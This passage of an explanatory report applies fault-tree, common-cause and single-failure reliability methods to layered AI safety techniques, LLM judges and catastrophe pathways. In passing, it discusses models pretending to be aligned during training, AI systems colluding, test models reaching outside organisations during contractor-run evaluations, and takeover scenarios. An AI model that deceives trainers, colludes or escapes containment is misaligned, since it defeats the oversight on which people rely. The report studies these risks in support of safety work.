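- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, following rules that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor labels the training data for a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
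- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats.
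- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

A failure mode is a condition in which a technique might not provide safety. The seven that Dung and Mai consider are:

- S: developers cannot or will not pay the "safety tax", the cost of using a safer method, which is usually lower performance.
- J: AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
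- D: models develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned early in training.
- L: AI systems collude with each other.
- M: emergent misalignment occurs, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- E: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- G: a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way, for example by being honest only in situations like those in training.

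Their table matches the techniques to the modes as follows:

| Technique | Failure modes | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | J, D, M, E, G | |
| RLAIF | J, D, L, M, E, G | |
| Weak-to-strong training | J, D, L, M, E, G | |
| Debate | J, L, M, E, G | S |
| Representation engineering | D, G | |
| Scientist AI | S | J, L |
| Iterated amplification | S, G | |

### Turning the table into cut sets

Let the top event be that every technique in use fails, and suppose for now that a failure mode always defeats the techniques listed with it. For a developer who combines RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, the formula is

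(J + D + M + E + G) · (J + D + L + M + E + G) · (J + D + L + M + E + G) = J + D + M + E + G

There are five minimal cut sets, all of order one. Collusion drops out by absorption, because RLHF withstands it and every event that defeats RLHF also defeats the other two techniques. The combined formula therefore reduces to the formula for RLHF alone. On this reading, the other two techniques add no protection against any of the seven modes beyond what RLHF already provides.

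Debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses:

(J + L + M + E + G) · (D + G) = G + D·J + D·L + D·M + D·E

Dangerous generalisation is the only single point of failure. The other four minimal cut sets pair deception with a mode that defeats debate. If debate also proves too expensive, {D, S} becomes a fifth pair. Dung and Mai consider combining the techniques a large opportunity if they are compatible, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

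Representation engineering and Scientist AI, another pair in the table, share no failure mode. Together they give (D + G)·S, which has two minimal cut sets of order two. But S may be very likely. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI because it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models. If companies did avoid it, the second layer would never exist. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project would be under less pressure to avoid this loss of capability.

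### Where the table and the text disagree

Dung and Mai's table clears iterated amplification of deception and collusion, but their text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Their discussion supports the text on deception, since it exempts only debate and Scientist AI from that mode. The difference affects the cut sets. For representation engineering combined with iterated amplification, the table gives

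(D + G) · (S + G) = G + D·S

while the text gives

(D + G) · (S + D + L + G) = G + D

Deception needs a partner in the first formula and is a single point of failure in the second.

The entry for Scientist AI has a similar problem. The table lists its vulnerability to capability jumps as unclear, but the text describes such jumps as a failure mode, because a very capable system might develop goals or cause great harm even without goals. Counting capability jumps as a failure mode would make J a single point of failure for Scientist AI combined with RLHF.

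In their table and detailed analysis, Dung and Mai list representation engineering as vulnerable to both deception and dangerous generalisation. They include dangerous generalisation because training against a model's internal signs of deception might teach it to deceive more effectively. This explanation makes the detailed analysis a better guide than their discussion, where they write that representation engineering is vulnerable only to deception. If that were right, debate and representation engineering would have no single point of failure.

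These disagreements matter less than the assumption that a failure mode always defeats a technique. Dung and Mai require only a "non-negligible chance" of failure. Suppose that dangerous generalisation has a probability of 0.2 and, when it occurs, defeats debate and representation engineering independently with probability 0.5 each. Both then fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.2 if it always defeated them. The cut set now has order three, because it includes the condition and each technique's failure to cope with it. The two failures are still not independent overall, because they share that condition. Each technique fails through this mode with probability 0.1, so assuming independence would give a joint probability of 0.01, one fifth of the correct figure.

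The single points of failure in these formulas are therefore possible common causes, and no one knows how often each would defeat a technique. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are inferences. For example, because RLAIF changes a model in much the same way as RLHF, they assume that it does not prevent emergent misalignment.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

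Researchers have measured how often different language models are wrong about the same inputs, which is a narrower kind of dependence. These shared errors matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to rate, monitor or review another.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

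These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. They show that models tend to make the same mistake, but they do not measure how often one model misses what another has missed. That rate determines whether two safety layers fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree on many answers simply because both are right:

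similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and it was still 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In multiple-choice tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B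 51%. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average judge was wrong about 32% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

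Kohli expresses the loss of independence as an effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Ambiguous sentences, where the majority view isn't clearly right, may explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

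Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on pairs of answers, asking which was better. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. A correlation is hard to interpret as a risk, but if two judges have the same error rate p, it gives the chance that one is wrong when the other is:

p + φ(1 − p)

Applied to the average figures from both studies, this gives:

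| Judges and task | Average error rate | Error correlation | Chance that one judge is wrong if another is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges, sentence pairs | 32% | 0.39 | 59% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight judges, general answers | 34% | 0.20 | 47% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok, general answers | 8% | 0.56 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok, safety data | 29% | 0.60 | 72% |

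On general answers, the three leading models were much more accurate than the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the leading models' remaining errors overlapped more. A developer who multiplied two 8% error rates would expect both judges to be wrong in 0.6% of cases, but these figures imply nearly 5%. In beta-factor terms, more than half of each judge's errors are shared, compared with 1% to 2% of failures for US reactor pumps.

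That comparison is rough, since a benchmark question is not a demand on a safety system. Mistakes in the benchmark could also exaggerate the overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all good judges appear to make the same error, and a few such cases have a large effect when judges are wrong only 8% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes hardly changed their estimate for a group of open-weight judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

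Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's study, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different families.

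### Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the missile-interceptor task that Knight and Leveson gave students in the 1980s. The researchers used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million inputs.

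At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

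Taking the majority output of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half of the total. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting did less against the mistakes that many programs shared. If the programs had failed independently, three of them would have produced less than one wrong majority in the million inputs.

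Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reports similar results from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking the majority output of five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

### A shared testing contractor

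Safety layers can also depend on the same organisation. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run by one contractor, Irregular, which both developers relied on to keep the tests contained. If the same mistake in Irregular's test environment or procedures allowed both incidents, a fault tree should include that mistake as one basic event under both developers' branches, like the shared fuel tank of the two-engined aircraft.

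A shared contractor does not establish a shared cause, because its staff could have made unrelated mistakes in the two tests. Anthropic's models also reached outside organisations during tests in 2026, but those cases belong in this common-cause group only if the same contractor, environment or procedure failed in them too.

### The case for layers of different kinds

Most of the measurements above compare language models with each other, so they provide little evidence about layers that work differently. Dung and Mai also limit their table to training and design techniques, leaving out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance. They regard these as promising additions because they are so different from those techniques.

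Ghanem argues that developers can restore much of the lost independence. Programs that detect memory errors and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification do not rely on a language model's assumptions about which code looks normal. Their main limitation is what they cover. A memory checker will not detect that a program gives the wrong person access to a file. A proof cannot show that the specification was right, so a wrong specification could defeat every layer that checks against it.

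Ghanem cites Ron and colleagues as evidence that shared failures concentrate in unclear specifications, but their analysis only partly supports this. The most common shared fault was the mistaken circle, which they treat as a programming error. Ambiguity explained a smaller group of failures involving angles.

Even among language models, errors are much less correlated in some pairs than in others. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models. On average, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the open-weight models 34%. These figures imply that both models in a pair would be wrong in about 5% of cases, whether a leading model is paired with another leading model or with an open-weight one. As a second layer, an open-weight judge would therefore be about as useful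 as another leading model, although it would raise more false alarms.

This holds only if either judge can stop a bad output. Under majority voting, weak judges can outvote strong ones. The panel that mixed leading and open-weight models was equivalent to twice as many independent votes as the leading models alone (GPT, Claude and Grok), but it was right less often, 91.5% of the time compared with 93.3%.

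People are another source of diversity. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But a person who sees a model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt it. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first.

### Data for estimating a beta factor

To estimate a beta factor, developers would have to run every safety layer on every test case. In normal operation, the first layer to catch a dangerous output stops it, so nobody learns whether the next layer would have caught it too. With these results, the beta factor for two layers is the share of each layer's misses that the other layer also missed, minus the overlap expected by chance.

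When there are more than two layers, developers should count how many failed in each case, as the alpha-factor model does for pumps. Kohli's results already allow this count for judges. At least one judge was wrong on 710 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of those, or about 7%. Developers should also record which layers failed. Hossain and colleagues altered the correct answers in a data set so that a vulnerable group of judges was wrong together more often. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

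When one AI checks another's work, Ghanem proposes a ratio that takes less data to estimate:

(share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted flaws that it misses)

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 30% of the flaws in code written by a related model but 10% of those that researchers planted, the ratio is 3, and three times as many flaws escape as would if the two failed independently. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, since a checker may share a model's blind spots about access rights but not about memory errors.

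Measuring how often reliable layers fail together requires very large tests. If two layers each miss 1% of dangerous outputs and have a beta factor of 0.1, both will miss the same output about once in 1,000, so a test of 10,000 dangerous outputs would produce about ten joint failures. Developers would also have to repeat the tests whenever they changed a model, whereas reactor engineers can combine decades of data from similar pumps. Recording each layer's base model, training data, software tools and testing contractor would help developers trace joint failures to a cause.

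Some of Dung and Mai's failure modes would remain hard to measure. A model that pretends to be aligned may behave well throughout the tests, so a beta factor estimated from those tests would leave out failures caused by deception. According to Dung and Mai, deception can defeat RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training at the same time.

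## Failures that depend on the order of events

Even when two components fail for unrelated reasons, the order of their failures can decide whether an accident happens. Bell's engineers noticed this in the hot-water tank, where a relief valve that sticks before the heating fails is more dangerous than one that sticks afterwards. An ordinary cut set lists only which events occur, so it is the same for both orders, but dynamic fault trees add gates that distinguish between them.

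### The switch and the backup

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system with a main unit, a backup, and a switch that brings the backup into use. There are three basic events:

- P: the main unit fails.
- B: the backup fails.
- S: the switch fails and can no longer change over to the backup.

If the switch fails first, the system fails as soon as the main unit does, even though the backup still works. If the main unit fails first, the switch has already activated the backup, so a later switch failure has no effect.

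An ordinary fault tree gives P·B + P·S, with the minimal cut sets {P, B} and {P, S}. {P, B} is correct because losing both units brings the system down in either order. {P, S} is wrong because P and S don't cause the top event if P comes first. They form the cut sequence ⟨S, P⟩, where a cut sequence is a set of basic events that causes the top event only if they occur in a given order.

Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a method for finding cut sequences that treats every gate as an ordinary one, finds the minimal cut sets and then adds the order requirements. Even without the order requirements, these cut sets are useful for prevention, because ruling out one event from each prevents the accident.

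### How much the order matters

Suppose the main unit and the switch fail independently, each at a constant rate of 0.01 a year. Over ten years, each fails with probability 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095, and both fail with probability 0.0091. Since the rates are equal, the two are equally likely to fail first, so the harmful order has half that probability, 0.0045.

Unequal rates need more care. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the probability that the switch fails before the main unit as λₛ/(λₛ + λₚ), where λₛ and λₚ are the two failure rates. That is correct if there is no time limit. It is not the probability that the switch failed first, given that both failed within ten years. If the switch's rate is only 0.001 a year, the formula gives 1/11. Multiplying this by the probability that both fail within ten years (0.00095) gives 0.00009, but the true probability of the harmful order is 0.00047, more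 than five times as high. When two rare failures both happen within the same period, either order is about equally likely, whatever the rates. The correct formula for a period t is

P(S, then P, by time t) = (1 − e^(−λₚt)) − λₚ/(λₚ + λₛ) · (1 − e^(−(λₚ + λₛ)t))

### The four dynamic gates

Dynamic fault trees keep the AND and OR gates and add four others:

- The output of a priority-AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur in order from left to right.
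- A spare gate has a main component and one or more spares, which replace it in a fixed order. Its output occurs when the main component has failed and no working spare is available.
- A functional dependency gate has a trigger event that makes a group of other events occur as well.
- A sequence-enforcing gate prevents its inputs from occurring in any order except left to right.

The switch example needs a priority-AND gate, because the switch can fail before or after the main unit and only one order does harm. A sequence-enforcing gate suits a part that cannot corrode until its sealed casing cracks.

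In a spare gate, each spare has a dormancy factor, which multiplies its failure rate while it is idle. A "cold" spare has a factor of 0 and cannot fail before use, while a "hot" spare has a factor of 1 and fails as often as a component in service. Two spare gates can share one spare, which goes to whichever main component fails first. If one event disables both main components at once, the tree does not determine which of them gets the spare. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that programs handle this case differently, so the same tree can give different results.

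A functional dependency gate might represent a network failure (the trigger) that cuts off three processors. Without repairs, ordinary OR gates can model the same dependency, with the network failure as an input to each processor's gate. Two more flexible variants let the trigger cause the other events only with a certain probability, or raise their failure rates.

Spares also help only if the system detects a failure in time. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that a faulty processor can pass wrong data to working ones before the system isolates it, which makes the undetected fault a single point of failure. Suppose each processor fails with probability 0.01, one working processor is enough, and 1% of failures go undetected and bring down the whole system. A system with two processors then fails with probability 0.0003, and two thirds of that comes from undetected faults. Adding a third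 processor leaves the total at about 0.0003, because the new processor can also fail undetected.

### The same system as a Markov chain

Analysts usually solve a dynamic fault tree by converting it into a Markov chain, which lists a system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. Stamatelatos and colleagues convert the switch example into a chain with four states. They assume that the spare is cold and that, once in use, it fails at the same rate as the main unit.

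| State | Condition | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything works | Main unit fails (rate λₚ, to state 2); switch fails (rate λₛ, to state 3) |
| 2 | Backup in use | Backup fails (rate λₚ, to state F) |
| 3 | Switch failed, main unit running | Main unit fails (rate λₚ, to state F) |
| F | System failed | Nothing |

State 2 ignores the switch, since its failure no longer matters. The order of events is therefore part of the states themselves. Each state has an equation for how its probability changes, which is the flow in minus the flow out:

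- dp₁/dt = −(λₚ + λₛ)·p₁
- dp₂/dt = λₚ·p₁ − λₚ·p₂
- dp₃/dt = λₛ·p₁ − λₚ·p₃
- dp_F/dt = λₚ·p₂ + λₚ·p₃

If the system starts in state 1, the solution for the failed state is

p_F(t) = 1 − (λₚ + λₛ)/λₛ · e^(−λₚt) + λₚ/λₛ · e^(−(λₚ + λₛ)t)

If both rates are 0.01 a year, the probability that the system fails within ten years is 0.0091. Half of that probability comes from paths through state 3, the harmful order calculated earlier, and half from paths through state 2, where the backup takes over and then fails.

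The table compares this result with two others, with a failure rate of 0.01 a year for every component:

| Model | Probability of failure in ten years |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AND and OR gates | 0.0173 |
| Priority-AND gate for the switch, hot spare | 0.0132 |
| Priority-AND gate for the switch, cold spare | 0.0091 |

The ordinary tree nearly doubles the estimated risk because it counts switch failures that come too late to matter and backup failures that cannot happen while the backup is idle. Engineers often accept both errors, partly because they make the estimate too high rather than too low.

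### State explosion and how to split the tree

Three components that can each be working or failed have eight possible combinations, but 16 possible histories if the chain has to record the order of the failures. For ten components, the numbers are 1,024 and 9,864,101. Programs can merge histories whose order makes no difference, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of components.

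The main remedy is to solve the tree in parts. Suppose a plant has ten independent copies of the switch system. One Markov chain for the whole plant would have 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) states. An analyst could instead solve the four-state chain once, use the result as the probability of each of ten basic events, and solve the rest of the tree by ordinary methods.

Basgöze and colleagues automated this approach. Their program finds subtrees that contain dynamic gates and share no events with the rest of the tree. It solves each as a Markov chain, replaces it with a single basic event and converts the remaining tree into a binary decision diagram. It solved nearly all of the 124 dynamic trees they tested within a second, often thousands of times as fast as using a single chain for the whole tree. But the selection of trees favoured the method, because they made 40 of them by inserting the same small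 dynamic subtree into ordinary fault trees and adapted eight others to contain parts that the program could separate.

The program offers little advantage when one dynamic subtree makes up most of the tree. That could be a problem for AI risk, where one event, such as intense competition between developers, may affect nearly every branch. The program also requires constant failure rates and does not model repairs.

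Ruijters and Stoelinga describe another approach, which converts each gate and basic event into a small chain and combines the chains one at a time. The program deletes unneeded states after each step, so it never has to build the full, unreduced chain.

Analysts whose software handles only ordinary gates can approximate the order by dividing time into intervals, a technique that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe for tracking how risk changes over time. In the switch example, "the switch fails" becomes ten events, one for each year, and so does "the main unit fails". The switch fails in an earlier year in 45 of the 100 pairs, and both fail in the same year, in an unknown order, in ten more. Counting those ten as harmful gives 0.0050, slightly above the true value of 0.0045. The method requires ten times as many basic events and produces far more cut sets in a large tree.

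### Timing in AI pathways

Order only matters if the events could happen in more than one order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) depicts a sudden loss of control, taken from a work of fiction, as a single chain of events: somebody develops a superintelligent AI, the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. The AI cannot build drones before it exists. A sequence-enforcing gate would describe this chain but would not change the calculated probability, because multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones already accounts for the order. The same is true of Carlsmith's six premises.

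A race between dangerous capabilities and safeguards is different, since either could come first. Barrett and Baum give an example when discussing ASI-PATH, the fault tree in which an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world. Enhanced human abilities might let people keep up with such an AI, but the technology may not exist before the AI does, in which case it would not help.

The priority-OR gate, a variant of the priority-AND gate, is a better choice for this race between a dangerous capability and a safeguard. Its output occurs if the leftmost input occurs before the others, whether or not the others ever occur. A priority-AND gate does not fit because its output would require the safeguard to arrive eventually, and the danger is at least as great if it never does. If the capability and the safeguard arrive at constant rates c and s, with no time limit, the capability comes first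 with probability c/(c + s).

ASI-PATH has only ordinary gates. One of its OR gates joins two ways limits on self-improvement could fail. In a hard takeoff, the AI improves too fast for people to intervene, and in a soft takeoff it improves slowly enough that they can. A separate part of the tree contains the failure of safety measures taken during takeoff, such as training the AI towards safer goals. Barrett and Baum note that a hard takeoff might leave no opportunity for these measures, but their diagram does not connect the two events. A functional dependency gate triggered by the hard takeoff could connect them. Without it, an analyst who multiplied the two probabilities would underestimate the risk.

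The link between takeoff speed and uncorrected goals is also a matter of degree. Suppose trainers would correct an AI's unsafe goals at a constant rate, taking one year on average. The probability that the goals are still unsafe at the end of the takeoff is 99.7% if the takeoff lasts a day, 61% if it lasts six months and 5% if it lasts three years. A model with only two branches, "hard" and "soft", leaves out most of this variation.

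Barrett and Baum also describe a trade-off that no order gate can represent. Creating the AI earlier may make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, because hardware and software would be less advanced, but it would also leave less time to design the AI safely. Changing the date of one event therefore makes some other events more likely and others less likely. An analyst could calculate the risk separately for several possible dates, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of its date.

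### A warning before or after wide deployment

A search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no dynamic fault tree of an AI catastrophe, though one may exist. The tree below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers. It models an AI system with a dangerous flaw that an early incident might reveal before the system is widely used.

The basic events are:

- F: the system has a dangerous flaw that testing misses.
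- D: developers deploy the system widely.
- W: a warning incident reveals the flaw.
- R: developers fail to act on the warning.
- C: the flaw causes a catastrophe once the system is in wide use.

In the tree, a warning after wide deployment counts as too late, because by then so many people and organisations depend on the system that it can't be withdrawn.

```
Catastrophe (AND)
├─ F: dangerous flaw
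├─ C: flaw causes a catastrophe in wide use
└─ Flawed system reaches wide use (OR)
   ├─ D occurs before W (priority-OR)
   └─ Ignored warning (AND)
      ├─ W occurs, then D (priority-AND)
      └─ R: developers fail to act
```

The catastrophe can happen in two ways. In the first, F, D and C occur and no warning comes before D. In the second, all five events occur, with W before D.

Suppose that F has a probability of 0.2, C of 0.1 and R of 0.3, and that D and W each occur at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. Over ten years, deployment comes first with probability 0.432, and a warning comes first and deployment follows with probability 0.200. The probability of catastrophe is then

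0.2 × 0.1 × (0.432 + 0.200 × 0.3) = 0.0098

The first route accounts for 88% of this. An ordinary tree would represent only whether a warning occurs within the ten years and whether developers act on it. It would give 0.0070, which is too low because it counts warnings that arrive after deployment as protection. Ignoring the order made the estimate too high in the switch example, so an analyst cannot assume that doing so always overestimates the probability.

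An event tree could also represent this pathway, but the analyst would have to supply the probability that the warning comes first, whereas the dynamic fault tree calculates it from the two rates.

The model can also compare policies. Halving the rate of deployment reduces the ten-year risk from 0.0098 to 0.0060, while doubling the rate of warnings reduces it only to 0.0082. But much of the benefit of slower deployment comes from delaying deployment past the ten-year limit. With no time limit, each policy reduces the risk from 0.0130 to 0.0107.

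In this tree, a warning incident is a failure that makes the catastrophe less likely if it happens early. Ruijters and Stoelinga observe that priority-AND gates can have this property and that it often indicates a modelling error or a poor design. Here it is intentional, because people sometimes learn from accidents. Because of this property, a list of ordinary minimal cut sets would not fully describe the tree.

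### Gradual change, feedback and reversals

Each event in a dynamic fault tree has either occurred or not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes processes that fit this format poorly, such as competitive pressure that weakens safeguards and growing dependence on AI that leaves people with fewer ways to intervene. An analyst could use the type of dependency gate that raises failure rates, so that the event "competition intensifies" makes each safeguard more likely to fail, although the rates would rise in one sudden step. Using several steps would better approximate gradual erosion, but each would add states to the Markov chain, and the analyst would need evidence for where one step ends and the next begins.

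Constant rates cause a related problem. They imply that a breakthrough has the same chance of happening in any month if it has not happened already, even though research builds on earlier work. Some programs let the analyst replace a basic event with a chain of several stages, which can approximate other patterns of timing but again adds more states.

Dynamic trees can represent some kinds of mutual dependence. For example, Stamatelatos and colleagues model a power system and a cooling system that each need the other, using a pair of functional dependency gates so that the failure of either disables both. Feedback between AI developers would be harder to represent. If one company shortens its safety tests, its rivals may shorten theirs, which puts pressure on the first to cut further. Because the effect grows with each round and no single failure triggers the rest, a simulation that updates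 each company's behaviour over time would suit this better than a fault tree.

The order of two events can be unclear if one of them is reversed and then happens again. Suppose developers deploy a system widely, withdraw it, see a warning incident in a smaller trial and then redeploy it, so that deployment comes both before and after the warning. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out the same ambiguity for machines, where it is unclear whether a priority-AND gate's output should occur if its second input is repaired and then fails again.

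Nor does the order of two events show that the first caused the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability of a permanent existential outcome, E, into outcomes with and without a specified catastrophe, C:

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the probability of avoiding every such outcome after the catastrophe. The last term includes gradual and permanent disempowerment. The first term covers every case in which both C and E occur, even if people were already losing power and the catastrophe made no difference. The paper therefore attributes the outcome to the catastrophe only with a separate explanation of how the catastrophe contributed. The output of a priority-AND gate needs the same kind of explanation, because it depends only on which event came first.

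## The single-failure criterion in nuclear power and aviation, and its AI counterparts

Most of the methods described so far need failure rates or probabilities. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation also use the single-failure criterion, which needs neither. It forbids any design in which one failure would defeat a safety function or, in aviation, cause a catastrophe. In a fault tree, this rules out minimal cut sets below a certain order, however improbable they are.

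### The nuclear rule

The US rule is in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets minimum design requirements for water-cooled reactors. *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence disables several components, that counts as one failure. For example, when a diesel generator fails and the pump it powers stops, the analyst counts one failure.

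Engineers typically apply the criterion in four steps:

1. They assume an initiating event, such as a complete break of the largest coolant pipe, and any damage it does to other equipment.
2. They assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity, because the on-site supply has to be sufficient without it.
3. They assume that one safety component fails, along with everything that depends on it. They repeat this for each component to find the failure that leaves the plant worst off.
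4. They check that the remaining equipment can still cool the reactor and contain its radioactive material.

The pumping system with one valve and two pumps would fail this analysis unless it had a second valve on a parallel pipe.

The single-failure criterion assumes that the initiating event has occurred, so the accident must require that event and at least two independent failures. Every minimal cut set therefore has order three or more, counting the initiating event.

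Whether the Goldsboro bomb, an example used by Ee and colleagues, meets the single-failure criterion depends on how consequential failures are treated. If the crash is the single failure, the bomb meets the criterion because one of its four safety mechanisms held. A nuclear engineer would instead treat the crash as the initiating event, attribute the three lost mechanisms to it and then assume one more failure, in which case the bomb would not meet the criterion.

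Passive components, such as pipes and tanks, work without moving or changing state. The appendix covers them separately from active components such as pumps. A system must survive the failure of any one active component if all the passive ones work, and the failure of any one passive component if all the active ones work. Engineers must always consider passive failures in electrical systems. For fluid systems, according to a footnote, the conditions for considering them are still "under development". In a 1977 paper, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained that they had usually judged passive failures in fluid systems too unlikely to assume on top of the initiating event, so applying the criterion depended partly on judgements of probability even though the criterion itself ignores probability.

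Some requirements in the appendix go further. The protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down, must normally keep its minimum redundancy while one channel is out of service. If the system has three sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem, it still works after one sensor fails. But if technicians disconnect one for testing, both others must work, so each becomes a single point of failure. A fourth sensor avoids this, as does setting the disconnected channel to signal a problem.

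The protection system can share components with the controls that run the reactor in normal operation. If a shared component fails, the remaining protection must still meet every redundancy requirement, so it has to survive a further failure. This matters because one faulty sensor could both start an accident and remove part of the protection against it.

### The aviation rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the systems of large airliners under section 25.1309 of Title 14. It revised the section in August 2024. A catastrophic failure condition must now meet two tests: it must be extremely improbable, and it must not result from a single failure. Less serious conditions have only a probability limit. The rule expresses these limits in words, and FAA guidance gives the approximate numbers:

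| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Can one failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | No |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Yes, if rare enough |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in the crew's workload | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, if rare enough |

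The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to system failures. That gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each.

Neither test can replace the other. Suppose two components each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during an hour of flight, and losing both destroys the aircraft. The design has no single point of failure, but the probability of a crash is one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit. Conversely, a manufacturer might calculate that a vital part fails only once in ten billion hours. The part would meet the probability limit, but nobody could confirm the figure by testing, because showing with 95% confidence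 that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. The ban on single failures protects against errors in such calculations.

The FAA's 1988 guidance had already advised manufacturers to assume that any single failure could happen, however improbable, but section 25.1309 did not explicitly ban single failures that cause a catastrophe until 2024. The revision also added requirements for cut sets of order two in which at least one failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another safeguard is impractical, that the catastrophe would still be remote once the hidden failure had occurred, and that the hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The relief valve that fails once in a million hours would meet this limit with monthly tests but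 not with yearly ones.

The overall probability test is still needed because a system can meet the numerical limits and fail it. A hidden failure with a probability of 10⁻³ and a visible one with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would together give a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophe.

Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is weaker than the nuclear criterion in one respect. It requires that a catastrophe take at least two failures, including the initiating one, whereas the nuclear criterion requires two in addition to the initiating event. But the aviation rule also limits the probability of each catastrophic condition, which the nuclear criterion does not.

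### The Boeing 737 MAX

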